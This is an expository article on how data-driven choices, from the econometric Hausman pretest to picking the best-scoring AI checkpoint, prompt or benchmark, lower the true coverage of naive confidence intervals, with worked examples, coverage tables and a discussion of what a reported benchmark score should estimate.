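# Confidence intervals after a data-driven choice: from the Hausman pretest to AI benchmark gains reported for a selected checkpoint

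## What a confidence interval on a benchmark score promises

A confidence interval is a range of values, calculated from a sample, that shows how far an estimate may lie from the true figure. For example, an opinion poll might put a party at 40%, give or take three points. The usual "95%" describes how often the method works. If a pollster drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true figure. The calculation assumes that the pollster chose what to estimate, and how, without looking at the data.

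Analysts often choose what to report after seeing the data. In economics, the Hausman pretest compares two estimates of the same quantity, and the economist uses the result to decide which one to report. AI developers save many versions of a model during training, try different prompts, run dozens of benchmarks and then publish a selection of the results. A confidence interval calculated in the usual way afterwards does not account for that choice. How much this matters depends on how the interval would have performed without the choice.

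### From item scores to an interval

A benchmark is a set of test questions, or items, with a rule for scoring the answers. In the simplest case, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the model's accuracy is the average score. Most current advice on error bars for such averages goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where Miller (2024) proposed treating the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The interval should contain the accuracy the model would reach over that whole population, which is called the target.

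A rule that turns data into an estimate of the target is an estimator, and here the estimator is plain averaging. Its bias is the gap between its average result over repeated samples and the target. For a model that nobody picked on the strength of its score, the bias is zero. Individual samples still miss, because some sets of items happen to be easier than others. The standard error measures the typical size of the miss. With accuracy p on n right-or-wrong items, it is

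SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A model that answers 300 of 500 items correctly has an accuracy of 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, since 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within that distance of its center. That gives 60% plus or minus 4.3 points, or 55.7% to 64.3%.

Statisticians judge a confidence interval by its coverage and its expected length. Coverage is the probability, over repeated samples, that the interval contains the target; nominal coverage is the stated probability, here 95%. Because coverage can vary with the true accuracy, which is unknown, they also look at minimum coverage, the lowest coverage over all possible values of the true accuracy. Expected length is the average width of the interval over repeated samples. It matters because an interval from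 0% to 100% always contains the true accuracy but is useless. In the example, the interval is 8.6 points wide, and halving that width would take four times as many items.

The choice of which accuracy to estimate matters even before anyone selects a model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of questions like them. The formula above gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the intervals are too wide, because they allow for chance in which questions were drawn, and that chance is not a source of error when only those questions matter. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found that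 some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People who consult a benchmark score usually plan to put other questions to the model, so they normally need generalized accuracy.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP, a reading test, has several questions on each passage, so a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for the grouping, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which repeats school math problems in several languages, it nearly doubled.

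### Small benchmarks and the normal approximation

The factor of 1.96 rests on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent scores are nearly normally distributed. A benchmark may have too few items for this approximation to work well. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, has 500 tasks, MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and a set of problems from the AIME mathematics contest has 15. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the approximation by simulation. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, generated results for benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time, and on smaller benchmarks it did so less often.

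The ordinary interval breaks down most clearly at extreme scores. If a model answers 20 out of 20 items correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, avoids this. It includes every value of the true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that value instead of from the observed score. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. For 300 out of 500 it runs from 55.6% to 64.2%, almost the same as the ordinary interval, so it has no disadvantage on larger benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

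Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a broader set of simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single accuracy. For the difference between two models on the same right-or-wrong items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two counts of disagreement before applying the usual kind of formula. In the simulations, it had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for the same comparison. Arawjo warns strongly against the bootstrap at these sizes. The bootstrap resamples the observed items many times and calculates the interval from the spread of the results. On paired right-or-wrong data, no version of it reached nominal coverage even at 100 items.

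These corrections deal with the shape of the sampling distribution for a model fixed in advance. A Wilson interval around the score of the best of twenty candidates does not account for the candidate having been chosen because it scored highest.

### Measuring a gain on the same items

Most benchmark claims concern a gain, which is the accuracy of one model minus that of a stated baseline. Suppose the baseline for the model at 60% answers 280 of the same 500 items correctly, or 56%, so the gain is 4 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gain would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. That is 3.1 points, which gives an interval from −2.1 to +10.1.

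That is wider than it needs to be. Both models faced the same items, so an unusually easy set would have lifted both scores, and much of that shared luck cancels in the subtraction. The paired formula accounts for it:

SE(gain) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B )

Here r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. It is 0 if one model's success on an item doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always succeed and fail on the same items. An evaluator can get the same answer by subtracting the scores item by item and computing the standard error of the mean difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats this as the two-model case of a method for comparing many models.

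Suppose the new model alone is right on 71 items, the baseline alone is right on 51, and the two agree on the remaining 378. Then r is about 0.5, and the standard error of the 4-point gain falls to 2.2 points, for an interval from −0.3 to +8.3. If r were 0.8, as it might be for two closely related models, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the interval would run from +1.3 to +6.7, which excludes zero.

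Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about equal to that of one model alone. For two models of similar accuracy, this means that r is about 0.5. Readers can use the rule for a rough check when a developer publishes only the two scores. On a 500-item benchmark with a standard error of 2.2 points, the true gain has to be about 6 points for a team to have an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

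Some of the remaining error arises because a language model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the chance choice of benchmark questions. Asking each question several times and averaging reduces only the prediction noise. In one example, Wang compared two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified. With pairing and one answer per question, the gain was 1.7 times its standard error, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Averaging each question's score over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the ratio to 3.5. This average includes all five versions, good and bad, unlike a report of only the best one.

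### Where the data can decide what appears in print

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over many thousands of steps. Developers save copies at intervals, called checkpoints. Scores rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next, partly through real change and partly through noise, so the latest is not always the best and someone has to pick which one to release. According to Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, laboratories base every such decision on benchmark scores, from the mix of training data to the checkpoint they release. Laboratories work to improve their scores on about 50 priority evaluations and then report a subset of the public ones.

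The checkpoint is one of several places where scores can settle what a reader eventually sees.

| Choice | Candidates | How scores can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Two ways of measuring the same accuracy, such as an automatic grader's marks on every item and human marks on a few | A test of whether the two agree determines which one the evaluator uses |
| Checkpoint | Saved versions from one training run | The developer releases the version with the highest score |
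| Prompt | Wordings, formats and settings for one model | The evaluator keeps the wording that scores best |
| Model variant | Models from separate training runs, or with different training data | The developer publishes the best and shelves the others |
| Benchmark | All the tests the developer ran | The announcement features the tests with the largest gains |

Official guidance has begun to address this. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals with their results. An error bar alone does not satisfy the guidance, because the Network also tells evaluators to tune prompts and settings on different data from the set used for the final score. It lists failure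 to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out what a model can do.

The reason is that the formula for a single score uses only the accuracy and the number of items. A checkpoint at 60% on 500 items gets the same 4.3 points on each side whether it was the only candidate or the best of forty. This is fair for a checkpoint fixed in advance, because its score is about as likely to fall above its true accuracy as below it. Choosing the highest scorer favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by luck, so the winning score tends to exceed the winner's true accuracy. This bias is known as the winner's curse, and the formula does not shift the interval down to correct for it. Statisticians call an interval naive if the analyst computes it as though the choice had preceded the data. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in simulations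 and prompt-tuning experiments that reporting the winner's score can be too optimistic and can change which option a team would deploy.

### Coverage on average and coverage given the choice

Once a choice is involved, "95% coverage" can mean two things. Suppose a team has two checkpoints. A's true accuracy is 62% and B's is 58%, though the team knows neither figure. It tests each on a separate set of 500 items, so that both scores have a standard error of about 2.2 points and their errors are independent. It then publishes the higher score with the naive 95% interval. Over 1,000 repetitions of the whole exercise, the normal approximation gives these results:

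| Published checkpoint | Repetitions | Intervals containing its true accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 901 | 868 | 96% |
| B | 99 | 82 | 83% |
| Either | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The last row gives unconditional coverage, which is an average over everything the team might have selected. The rows for A and B give conditional coverage, which applies once we know which checkpoint won. B needs a lot of luck to beat A, so when it wins, its interval is often too high. A's coverage is slightly above nominal because B usually wins when A gets a very unlucky set of items, and A's misleadingly low interval then goes unreported.

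An auditor who checks hundreds of such announcements could accept 95% coverage on average, but a customer about to deploy B has an interval labeled 95% whose coverage is 83%. Average coverage is exactly 95% here because there are only two candidates and their standard errors are equal. With three or more candidates of similar quality, it also falls below 95%.

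## How a Hausman pretest changes coverage and length

The Hausman pretest, a preliminary test that the economist Jerry Hausman published in 1978, compares two estimators. One works under weak assumptions, and the other is more precise but needs an extra assumption to hold. The pretest checks that assumption on the same data used for the estimates. Economists and medical statisticians use it, and Stata, SAS, EViews and R all include it.

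The usual setting is panel data, where a researcher observes the same people, firms or places several times. For example, a researcher might use data on mothers in the US state of Georgia who each had five children to study how a baby's weight depends on the mother's age. Mothers differ in ways the data may not record, such as general health, and those differences affect all five babies. If healthier women also tend to have children later, a simple comparison of older and younger mothers mixes the effect of age with the effect of health.

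### Two estimators of one slope

Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione (2018), in *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the coverage probability*, use the standard model for such data. For individual i at time t, it is

y_it = a + β x_it + μ_i + ε_it

Here y is the outcome (birthweight), x is the explanatory variable, or covariate (age), and β is the slope, the change in y for a one-unit change in x. The individual effect μ_i represents all the lasting characteristics of mother i that the data do not record, and ε_it is random error. There are N individuals and T time periods. The target is β, whichever estimator the researcher uses. Some other intervals have a target that changes with the selected model. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald, 2015) compares several of them.

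To compute the fixed effects estimator, the researcher subtracts each mother's averages from her figures, which removes μ_i, and fits a line to what is left. The estimator is unbiased whether or not age is related to μ_i, but it uses only the changes within each mother's figures, not the differences between mothers.

The between estimator uses only those comparisons. It fits a line to the N pairs of averages, one pair per mother, and it is unbiased only if μ_i is uncorrelated with the covariate. Economists call that condition exogeneity. The random effects estimator is a weighted average of the other two:

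β_RE = w β_FE + (1 − w) β_B, with w = q / (q + r)

In the weight, q is the variance of the individual effect divided by the variance of the random error, plus 1/T. r is the covariate's variation between individuals divided by its variation within them. The more precise of the two estimators gets more weight. Under exogeneity, the random effects estimator has w times the variance of the fixed effects estimator, so its confidence interval is √w times as long.

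The main example in the 2018 paper has 100 individuals and 3 periods. An individual's covariate values at any two times have a correlation of 0.3, and the standard deviation of the individual effect is one third that of the random error. These values give a w of about 0.54 and make the random effects interval about 27% shorter than the fixed effects one. A researcher using fixed effects would need about 86% more individuals to get an interval as short, which is a strong temptation to use random effects.

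### The test and the interval that follows it

The pretest compares the fixed effects and between estimates. Under exogeneity both estimate β, so they should differ only by chance. The comparison is

h = (β_FE − β_B) / √( Var(β_FE) + Var(β_B) )

and the Hausman statistic is H = h². Textbooks often compare fixed effects with random effects instead. With a single covariate this gives the same statistic, because that difference is always 1 − w times the difference between the fixed effects and between estimates.

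Under exogeneity, h has a standard normal distribution, so a pretest at the 5% significance level rejects exogeneity when h is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The researcher reports the naive 95% fixed effects interval if the test rejects and the naive 95% random effects interval otherwise. The interval reported under this rule is the two-stage interval. Applied researchers usually run the pretest at 5% or 1%.

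The two-stage interval can contain β in two ways:

coverage = P(test passes and RE interval contains β) + P(test rejects and FE interval contains β)

On its own, the fixed effects interval contains β 95% of the time. The second probability is therefore 0.95 minus the probability that the test passes and the fixed effects interval contains β. Let g_RE and g_FE be each estimator's error divided by its standard error. For a 5% pretest, the coverage becomes

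0.95 + P(|g_RE| ≤ 1.96 and |h| ≤ 1.96) − P(|g_FE| ≤ 1.96 and |h| ≤ 1.96)

This is the nominal coverage plus a difference between two probabilities. If the researcher knows the variances, the pairs (g_RE, h) and (g_FE, h) each follow a bivariate normal distribution. Theorem 7 in the 2018 paper gives the means, variances and correlations, so a computer can evaluate the formula exactly for given covariate values. In practice researchers have to estimate the variances, so Kabaila and colleagues simulated the coverage for that case, using the exact formula to reduce the simulation error.

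The formula becomes simpler in a companion paper, Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione, in *Conditional assessment of the impact of a Hausman pretest on confidence intervals*, which treats the observed covariate values as fixed. Let d be the true gap between what the fixed effects and between estimators are estimating, measured in standard errors of their difference. Under exogeneity d is zero. Ignoring signs, which make no difference to the coverage:

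- h has mean d and variance 1.
- g_FE has mean 0 and variance 1, and its correlation with h is √(1 − w).
- g_RE has mean d√((1 − w)/w) and variance 1, and it is independent of h.

The independence in the last line holds because the random effects estimator is the most precise weighted average of the two. If h helped predict that estimator's random error, a researcher could use h to reduce the error, and the average would not be the most precise. The first probability in the coverage formula is therefore the product of two ordinary normal probabilities.

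### Why moderate correlation does the most harm

The following table applies the formula to the example above, with w at 0.54 and known variances.

| True gap d | RE interval's coverage if always used | Chance that a 5% pretest passes | Two-stage coverage, 5% pretest | Two-stage coverage, 50% pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| 1 | 85% | 83% | 85% | 91% |
| 2 | 54% | 48% | 75% | 92% |
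| 3 | 21% | 15% | 85% | 95% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 95% |

With no gap, the test nearly always passes, which does little harm because the random effects interval is valid. With a gap of 4, the random effects interval is almost always wrong, but the test detects the gap 98% of the time and the researcher reports the fixed effects interval instead. The pretest works poorly at intermediate gaps. At a gap of 2, the random effects estimate is off by 1.85 of its own standard errors on average, so its interval covers the true value much less often than it should, yet the test still passes about half the time.

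Suppose 1,000 researchers each drew a sample with a gap of 2. The test would not reject for 484 of them, and only 263 of their random effects intervals would contain β. It would reject for the other 516, and 491 of their fixed effects intervals would contain β. Altogether, 754 of the 1,000 intervals would contain β.

Coverage in these counts also depends heavily on the test result. It is 95% when the test rejects but only 54% when it passes, which is the result that reassures researchers. When there is no gap, coverage is instead lower after a rejection. The test then falsely rejects for 5% of researchers, and only about 69% of the fixed effects intervals they report contain β. Even the safe estimator loses coverage when the test selects it, because a false rejection usually means that the fixed effects estimate is far from β.

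In this example, a gap of 2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between the individual effect and an individual's average covariate value. (Even a perfect correlation could not produce a gap of 4 with 100 individuals, so the last row applies to larger samples.)

### How low coverage can fall

The 75% in the table agrees with simulations by Kabaila and colleagues, who used estimated variances and 20,000 runs for each curve and found a minimum coverage of about 0.75 for the 5% pretest. They also tried a pretest at the 50% level, which rejects when h is above 0.67 or below -0.67 and so chooses fixed effects far more often. Coverage then stayed much closer to 95%, though still below it. In the table it never falls below 91%. A researcher who wants decent coverage therefore has to set the pretest so that it rejects a true assumption half the time.

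Minimum coverage also depends on how much the covariate changes over time. If each individual's covariate hardly changes, the fixed effects estimator is imprecise, so the test, which relies on it, has little power. Measured in its own standard errors, the random effects estimator's bias is d multiplied by √(r/q). This multiplier is 0.93 at a covariate correlation of 0.3 and about 3.2 at 0.9. At 0.9, a gap of d = 1, which the test misses 83% of the time, therefore moves the random effects estimate more than three standard errors from the target. Minimum coverage at this correlation is about 21%.

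Coverage also depends on the size of the individual effect. Kabaila and colleagues found that, with a covariate correlation of 0.4, coverage was far below nominal when the individual effect's standard deviation was about a fifth of the random error's. Individual effects that small are easy to overlook. When the individual effect is much larger than the random error, comparisons between individuals are so noisy that the random effects estimator gives them little weight and nearly matches the fixed effects estimator.

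The econometrician Patrik Guggenberger had already reached a harsher conclusion for hypothesis tests in *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the size of a hypothesis test* (2010). A nominal 5% test of β after a Hausman pretest can have an asymptotic size of 1. The size of a test is the highest probability, over all values of the unknown parameters, that it rejects a true hypothesis, so in large samples there are situations in which this test almost always rejects the truth. Since a 95% interval contains exactly the values of β that a 5% test would not reject, its minimum coverage is one minus the test's size, or zero in this case. An earlier abstract by Guggenberger, *On the impact of a pretest of the random effects specification* (2008), traces severe distortion to covariates that vary little over time, which agrees with the calculation above. The figures of 0.75 and zero are compatible because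 the first holds the covariate's correlation at 0.3, while the second lets it range up to 1.

The same problem arises outside panel data. Economists also use Hausman's test to choose between ordinary least squares (the standard way of fitting a line) and two-stage least squares, which replaces the doubtful part of the covariate with variation from an outside source called an instrument. Guggenberger (2008), in *The Impact of a Hausman Pretest on the Size of Hypothesis Tests*, showed that the size given a passed pretest is 1 in large samples, even with strong instruments. He attributes this to the pretest's low power, meaning that it often misses correlations that are small but still large enough to distort the test that follows. Woutersen and Hausman (2018), in *Increasing the Power of Specification Tests*, have since proposed a version that detects violations more often. A more powerful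 test narrows the range of harmful correlations that go undetected, but some range remains as long as the test can miss them.

A minimum over every conceivable situation may be too pessimistic for a particular data set, so the companion paper examined two real data sets, using a 5% pretest for both. The minimum coverage was about 0.60 in the Georgia birth data and about 0.19 in a data set on US airfares, which relates fares in 1,149 city-pair markets over four periods to the largest carrier's market share.

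The minimum coverages of 0.60 and 0.19 both occur when the individual effect is tiny compared with the random error, and the data rule that out. For the births, the estimated ratio of the two variances was 0.66, with a 98% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.77. Using that interval, Kabaila and colleagues put the minimum coverage between 84% and 87%. For the airfares, where the estimated ratio was about 12.8, they put it between 90% and 91%. These figures are still short of 95%, but they are a fairer guide to the risk for a researcher with those data than 0.60 and 0.19. Those two minimums barely changed when Kabaila and colleagues replaced the model's normal errors with skewed, heavy-tailed ones.

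### Why the two-stage interval is not really shorter

The loss of coverage seems to bring a shorter interval, which is the reason to consider random effects. The two-stage interval is either the fixed effects interval or a random effects interval √w times as long, and both use the same estimate of the error variance, so it is never wider than the fixed effects interval from the same data. In the example, its expected length is 75% of the fixed effects interval's when the gap is zero and 87% when the gap is 2.

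A researcher can shorten any interval by accepting lower coverage. For a minimum coverage of 75%, the fixed effects interval only has to extend 1.15 standard errors on each side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. It is then 59% as long as the 95% interval, and its coverage is 75% whatever the correlation. The two-stage interval has the same minimum coverage but is on average at least 1.27 times as long as this 75% fixed effects interval, even when exogeneity holds.

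Kabaila and colleagues define the scaled expected length as the expected length of the two-stage interval divided by that of a fixed effects interval shortened to the same minimum coverage. For 100 individuals and 3 periods, they took the minimum coverage over all sizes of individual effect, all degrees of non-exogeneity and all covariate correlations from 0 to 0.8. They reported the smallest and largest ratios at five values of the covariate correlation.

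| Covariate correlation | 5% pretest, smallest to largest ratio | 50% pretest, smallest to largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.06 to 4.88 | 1.65 to 1.81 |
| 0.2 | 3.67 to 4.88 | 1.57 to 1.81 |
| 0.4 | 3.23 to 4.87 | 1.49 to 1.81 |
| 0.6 | 2.70 to 4.89 | 1.38 to 1.81 |
| 0.8 | 1.99 to 4.89 | 1.24 to 1.81 |

Every ratio is above 1, so the cut-down fixed effects interval is always shorter than the two-stage interval. We can also calculate the minimum coverage from the largest ratios, which occur where the two-stage interval is practically as long as the ordinary 95% fixed effects interval. That interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Dividing 1.96 by 4.89 shows that the cut-down interval extends 0.40 standard errors to each side, which gives coverage of about 31%. The same calculation with 1.81 gives about 72% for the 50% pretest.

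The fixed effects interval that is shorter than the two-stage one by a factor of almost five has coverage of only 31%, so nobody would want to publish it. The large ratios mostly reflect the worst case, which comes from covariates that hardly change over time. A researcher whose covariate has a correlation of 0.2 may reasonably object to being judged by that case. The ratios for the real data sets avoid this problem because they use the observed covariates and the plausible range of variance ratios. The pretest was supposed to bring an advantage, but even at the most favorable degree of correlation it brought a small disadvantage, with the two-stage interval 16% to 20% longer than the corresponding fixed effects interval for the births and 7% to 9% longer for the airfares.

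### Why a larger sample does not help

The worst-case loss of coverage from a Hausman pretest does not fade as the sample grows. More data lets the test detect smaller correlations, but it also narrows the intervals, so smaller biases reduce coverage. In *The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data* (2014), Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione plotted coverage against the correlation multiplied by √N, for samples of N = 25, 50, 100 and 1,000 individuals. The curves had nearly the same shape. In the example used here, coverage is lowest at a correlation of about 0.55 with 100 individuals and about 0.055 with 10,000, and is about 75% at both points.

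A 5% pretest rejects a true assumption 5% of the time at any sample size. If the threshold instead rises slowly as the sample grows, the test eventually picks the right estimator with near certainty for any fixed correlation. Statisticians call such a rule consistent. *Model Selection and Inference* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2005) calls it a myth that consistency lets a researcher with a large sample ignore how the estimator was chosen.

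Suppose the test in the example rejects only when H exceeds the natural logarithm of N, much like the Bayesian information criterion, a popular rule for choosing between models. The minimum coverage is then about 72% with 100 individuals, 53% with 10,000 and 37% with a million. Coverage falls because the threshold rises with N, so the test misses larger gaps, which lower coverage more. For any given correlation, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but the correlation with the lowest coverage moves toward zero, from about 0.56 to 0.07 to 0.008. This convergence is of little use to researchers because they don't know the true correlation and so can't tell whether their sample is large enough for coverage to be close to 95%.

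Another approach is to keep the pretest and correct the interval by estimating how the two-stage estimate varies from sample to sample. In *Can One Estimate the Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2005), Leeb and Pötscher showed that this approach does not work in general. They studied regressions in which a researcher tests whether to keep some extra variables and then reports the coefficient of another variable. The Hausman pretest fits this pattern because using fixed effects amounts to keeping an extra term for each individual's average covariate value, and using random effects amounts to dropping it.

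No estimate of the two-stage distribution can be uniformly consistent. An estimate can become accurate at each fixed value of the parameters as the sample grows, but at every large sample size there are other values at which it is wrong by more than a fixed amount, with probability close to 1. Those values lie within about 1/√n of each other, where n is the sample size, so close that tests have trouble telling them apart. The proof covers randomized methods, so the result applies to the bootstrap too.

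For the Hausman pretest, the reason is that coverage depends on the gap d, and the natural estimate of d is h, whose standard error is 1 at any sample size. A researcher who observes an h of 1 can't tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 2, and coverage differs by 19 points between them. In simulations based on the birth data, Kabaila and colleagues inserted an estimated degree of non-exogeneity into the coverage calculation and often got answers far from the true coverage. Inserting an estimated variance ratio worked well. They therefore use the data to narrow down the variance ratio but always take the worst case over the correlation.

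Valid intervals are still possible despite the impossibility result, which concerns estimating the distribution of the two-stage estimate. A researcher who always uses fixed effects does not need to estimate that distribution.

### Fixed effects, a compromise or a pretest

Guggenberger advises using fixed effects throughout when the goal is a test or a confidence interval for the slope, as do Kabaila and colleagues. When exogeneity holds, this makes the interval longer than it needs to be. In the main example, the fixed effects interval is about 36% longer than the random effects one. Researchers with good reason to believe in exogeneity may find the extra length hard to accept.

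Kabaila and Mainzer (2017), in *Confidence Intervals that Utilize Uncertain Prior Information about Exogeneity in Panel Data*, propose an interval that adjusts the center and width of the fixed effects interval by amounts that depend smoothly on h, so a small change in the data doesn't make the reported interval jump. When h is near zero, as it tends to be under exogeneity, their interval is on average substantially shorter than the fixed effects interval. When the absolute value of h exceeds 6, the two intervals are identical.

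A computer searches for adjustments that make the interval short under exogeneity while keeping coverage at or above 95% for every degree of correlation. The interval must then be somewhat longer than the fixed effects one for some correlations. Kabaila and Mainzer make the gain in squared length when exogeneity holds equal to the largest possible loss when it doesn't. On the airfare data, the minimum coverage was 0.949, against 0.19 for the two-stage interval. The method gives researchers what they wanted from the pretest, but they need special software to compute the interval, and the gain is only worth having if exogeneity is likely.

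Badi Baltagi, who wrote a textbook on panel data, still recommends pretesting, but with a second test. In *Hausman's Specification Test for Panel Data* (2024), Baltagi argues that a rejection shows that something is wrong with the model but does not by itself justify using fixed effects. The cause could be a covariate related to the random error, or a failure to model how the outcome depends on its own past. After a rejection, Baltagi suggests testing the fixed effects estimator against a third one, the Hausman–Taylor estimator, which assumes that some covariates are exogenous and others are not. Unlike fixed effects, it can estimate the effects of characteristics that stay constant for an individual, which economists need when they study wage gaps by race or sex, or the effect of distance on trade.

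The evidence for this procedure comes from simulations in *A Pretest Estimator for the Two-Way Error Component Model* (Baltagi, Bresson and Etienne, 2024). In a two-way model, both individuals and time periods have their own effects. The paper judges estimators mainly by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the target. In 1,000 repetitions of each design, with 200 or 300 individuals and 100 or 200 periods, the pretest estimator always came second to the ideal estimator for that design. In designs with 300 individuals and 100 periods where some covariates were correlated with the effects, nominal 5% tests after the pretest rejected true hypotheses 5% to 7% of the time, which corresponds to coverage of 93% to 95%.

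The simulations left out correlations that the Hausman test detects only some of the time, so their results don't necessarily contradict Guggenberger. In one set of designs, the covariates were unrelated to the individual and time effects, and in the other, the correlations were strong and the samples large. For example, one covariate had an average correlation of 0.59 with the individual effect in one design and 0.84 in another. Whenever those effects were present, the first Hausman test rejected random effects in all 1,000 repetitions with 300 individuals and 100 periods. The two sets of designs resemble the top row of the coverage table and the region beyond its bottom row, where a pretest does little harm.

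Those intermediate correlations also raise the two-stage estimator's mean squared error. In the one-covariate example with a 5% pretest, it is about 67% of the fixed effects estimator's when the gap is zero and about 166% at a gap of 2. A researcher who wants a good point estimate and believes that any correlation is either absent or large could reasonably accept that risk. Someone who has to publish a 95% interval for the slope can't, because passing the test does little to rule out the gaps that reduce coverage.

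## Deciding what the reported interval should cover

An economist who runs a Hausman pretest knows that the interval should cover the slope β. An evaluator who picks a checkpoint by its score has to decide which accuracy the interval should cover, because the published score could be read as an estimate of several, and the same interval can contain one and miss another.

### Four accuracies behind one score

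Checkpoints A and B again have true accuracies of 62% and 58%, and each is tested on a separate set of 500 items. Suppose A is a little unlucky and answers 300 items correctly, while B is very lucky and answers 315. The team releases B and announces a score of 63%, with a naive interval from 58.8% to 67.2%. In the table, a_k is the true accuracy of candidate k, s is the candidate with the highest score, and b is the budget, meaning the resources the team spends on choosing.

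| Target | Formula | Value here | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of the selected checkpoint | a_s | 58% | No |
| True accuracy of the best candidate | max a_k | 62% | Yes |
| Average accuracy of the whole procedure | θ(b) = E[a_s] | 61.6% | Yes |
| Accuracy on the benchmark's own items | average of B's chance of success on each of its 500 items | 63% | Yes |

A buyer about to deploy B needs the selected checkpoint's accuracy, which the interval does not cover. The best candidate's accuracy matters to a developer who wonders whether a more careful search would be worthwhile. It could also matter to a regulator who wants to know how capable a developer's strongest model is, released or not.

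A researcher who compares methods of training or tuning usually wants the average accuracy of the procedure. Zhang and colleagues define it for prompt tuning, where a program searches for the wording that makes a model score best:

θ(b) = E[ μ(W, â(b; D)) ]

D is the set of items the program uses for its search, â(b; D) is the prompt it returns after using budget b, and W is a fresh item. The function μ gives that prompt's average score on that item. The expectation E averages over new draws of D and W and any randomness in the search. The result is the accuracy to expect from running the whole search again and using the prompt it returns.

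With a fixed list of candidates, the procedure's accuracy is an average of their true accuracies, weighted by how often each one wins. In the example, A wins about 90% of the time, so the average is 0.902 × 62 + 0.098 × 58, or 61.6%. If the team tested each checkpoint on only 50 items, it would pick B more often and the average would fall to 60.6%. With 2,000 items each, the average would be almost exactly 62%. A procedure's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many items were used to test each checkpoint.

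The winner's score is a poor substitute for this average when one team tries more candidates than another. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues compared two systems of equal true quality by the best score each reached on the items used for its search. The first system came out ahead 48% of the time when each had three candidates, about what chance would give, and 94% of the time when it had 50 candidates and the other had three. Their reporting method, SIREN, estimates a related average that treats the finished search as fixed.

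Accuracy on the benchmark's own items has no item-sampling error. If B always gives the same answers, this accuracy is exactly 63% and needs no interval. If its answers vary between tries, the interval needs to cover only that variation. A regulator can check whether a developer reported a result honestly by rerunning the same items. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guidance on benchmark and generalized accuracy, leaves the choice between the two to the evaluator but recommends stating it. Readers can't infer the choice from the score, because the two estimates are often nearly the same and only their intervals differ.

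An evaluator who reports a gain also has to name the baseline. Suppose the buyer already runs a model with a true accuracy of 60%. Switching to B would lower accuracy by 2 points, switching to the best candidate would raise it by 2 points, and using the selection procedure would raise it by 1.6 points on average. If the evaluator reports only "a gain from checkpoint selection", that could mean any of these differences.

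Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separate three such claims about a rule for picking checkpoints. They measure all three on items that played no part in the choice:

- G is the rule's accuracy minus that of the last checkpoint, which a team could keep without any selection.
- H is the rule's accuracy minus that of the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, a common measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text.
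- D is the improvement in the rule's accuracy when it can use more validation data.

A positive H does not imply a positive G. In their mathematics experiments, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was worse on average than the last one, so a rule could beat the lowest-loss checkpoint and still gain nothing over keeping the last one.

### The winner's curse and regret

How far the winning score lies from the truth also depends on the target. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, work this out for randomized experiments such as A/B tests, in which a company tries several versions of a web page and adopts the best performer. They distinguish three goals: predicting how the chosen version will perform, comparing its estimate with the best version's true performance, and losing as little as possible by choosing the wrong version. Each has its own measure of error, given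 here with the values from the example:

- The selected winner's curse is the winning score minus the winner's true accuracy: 63 − 58 = 5 points.
- The global winner's curse is the winning score minus the best candidate's true accuracy: 63 − 62 = 1 point.
- Regret is the best candidate's true accuracy minus the winner's: 62 − 58 = 4 points.
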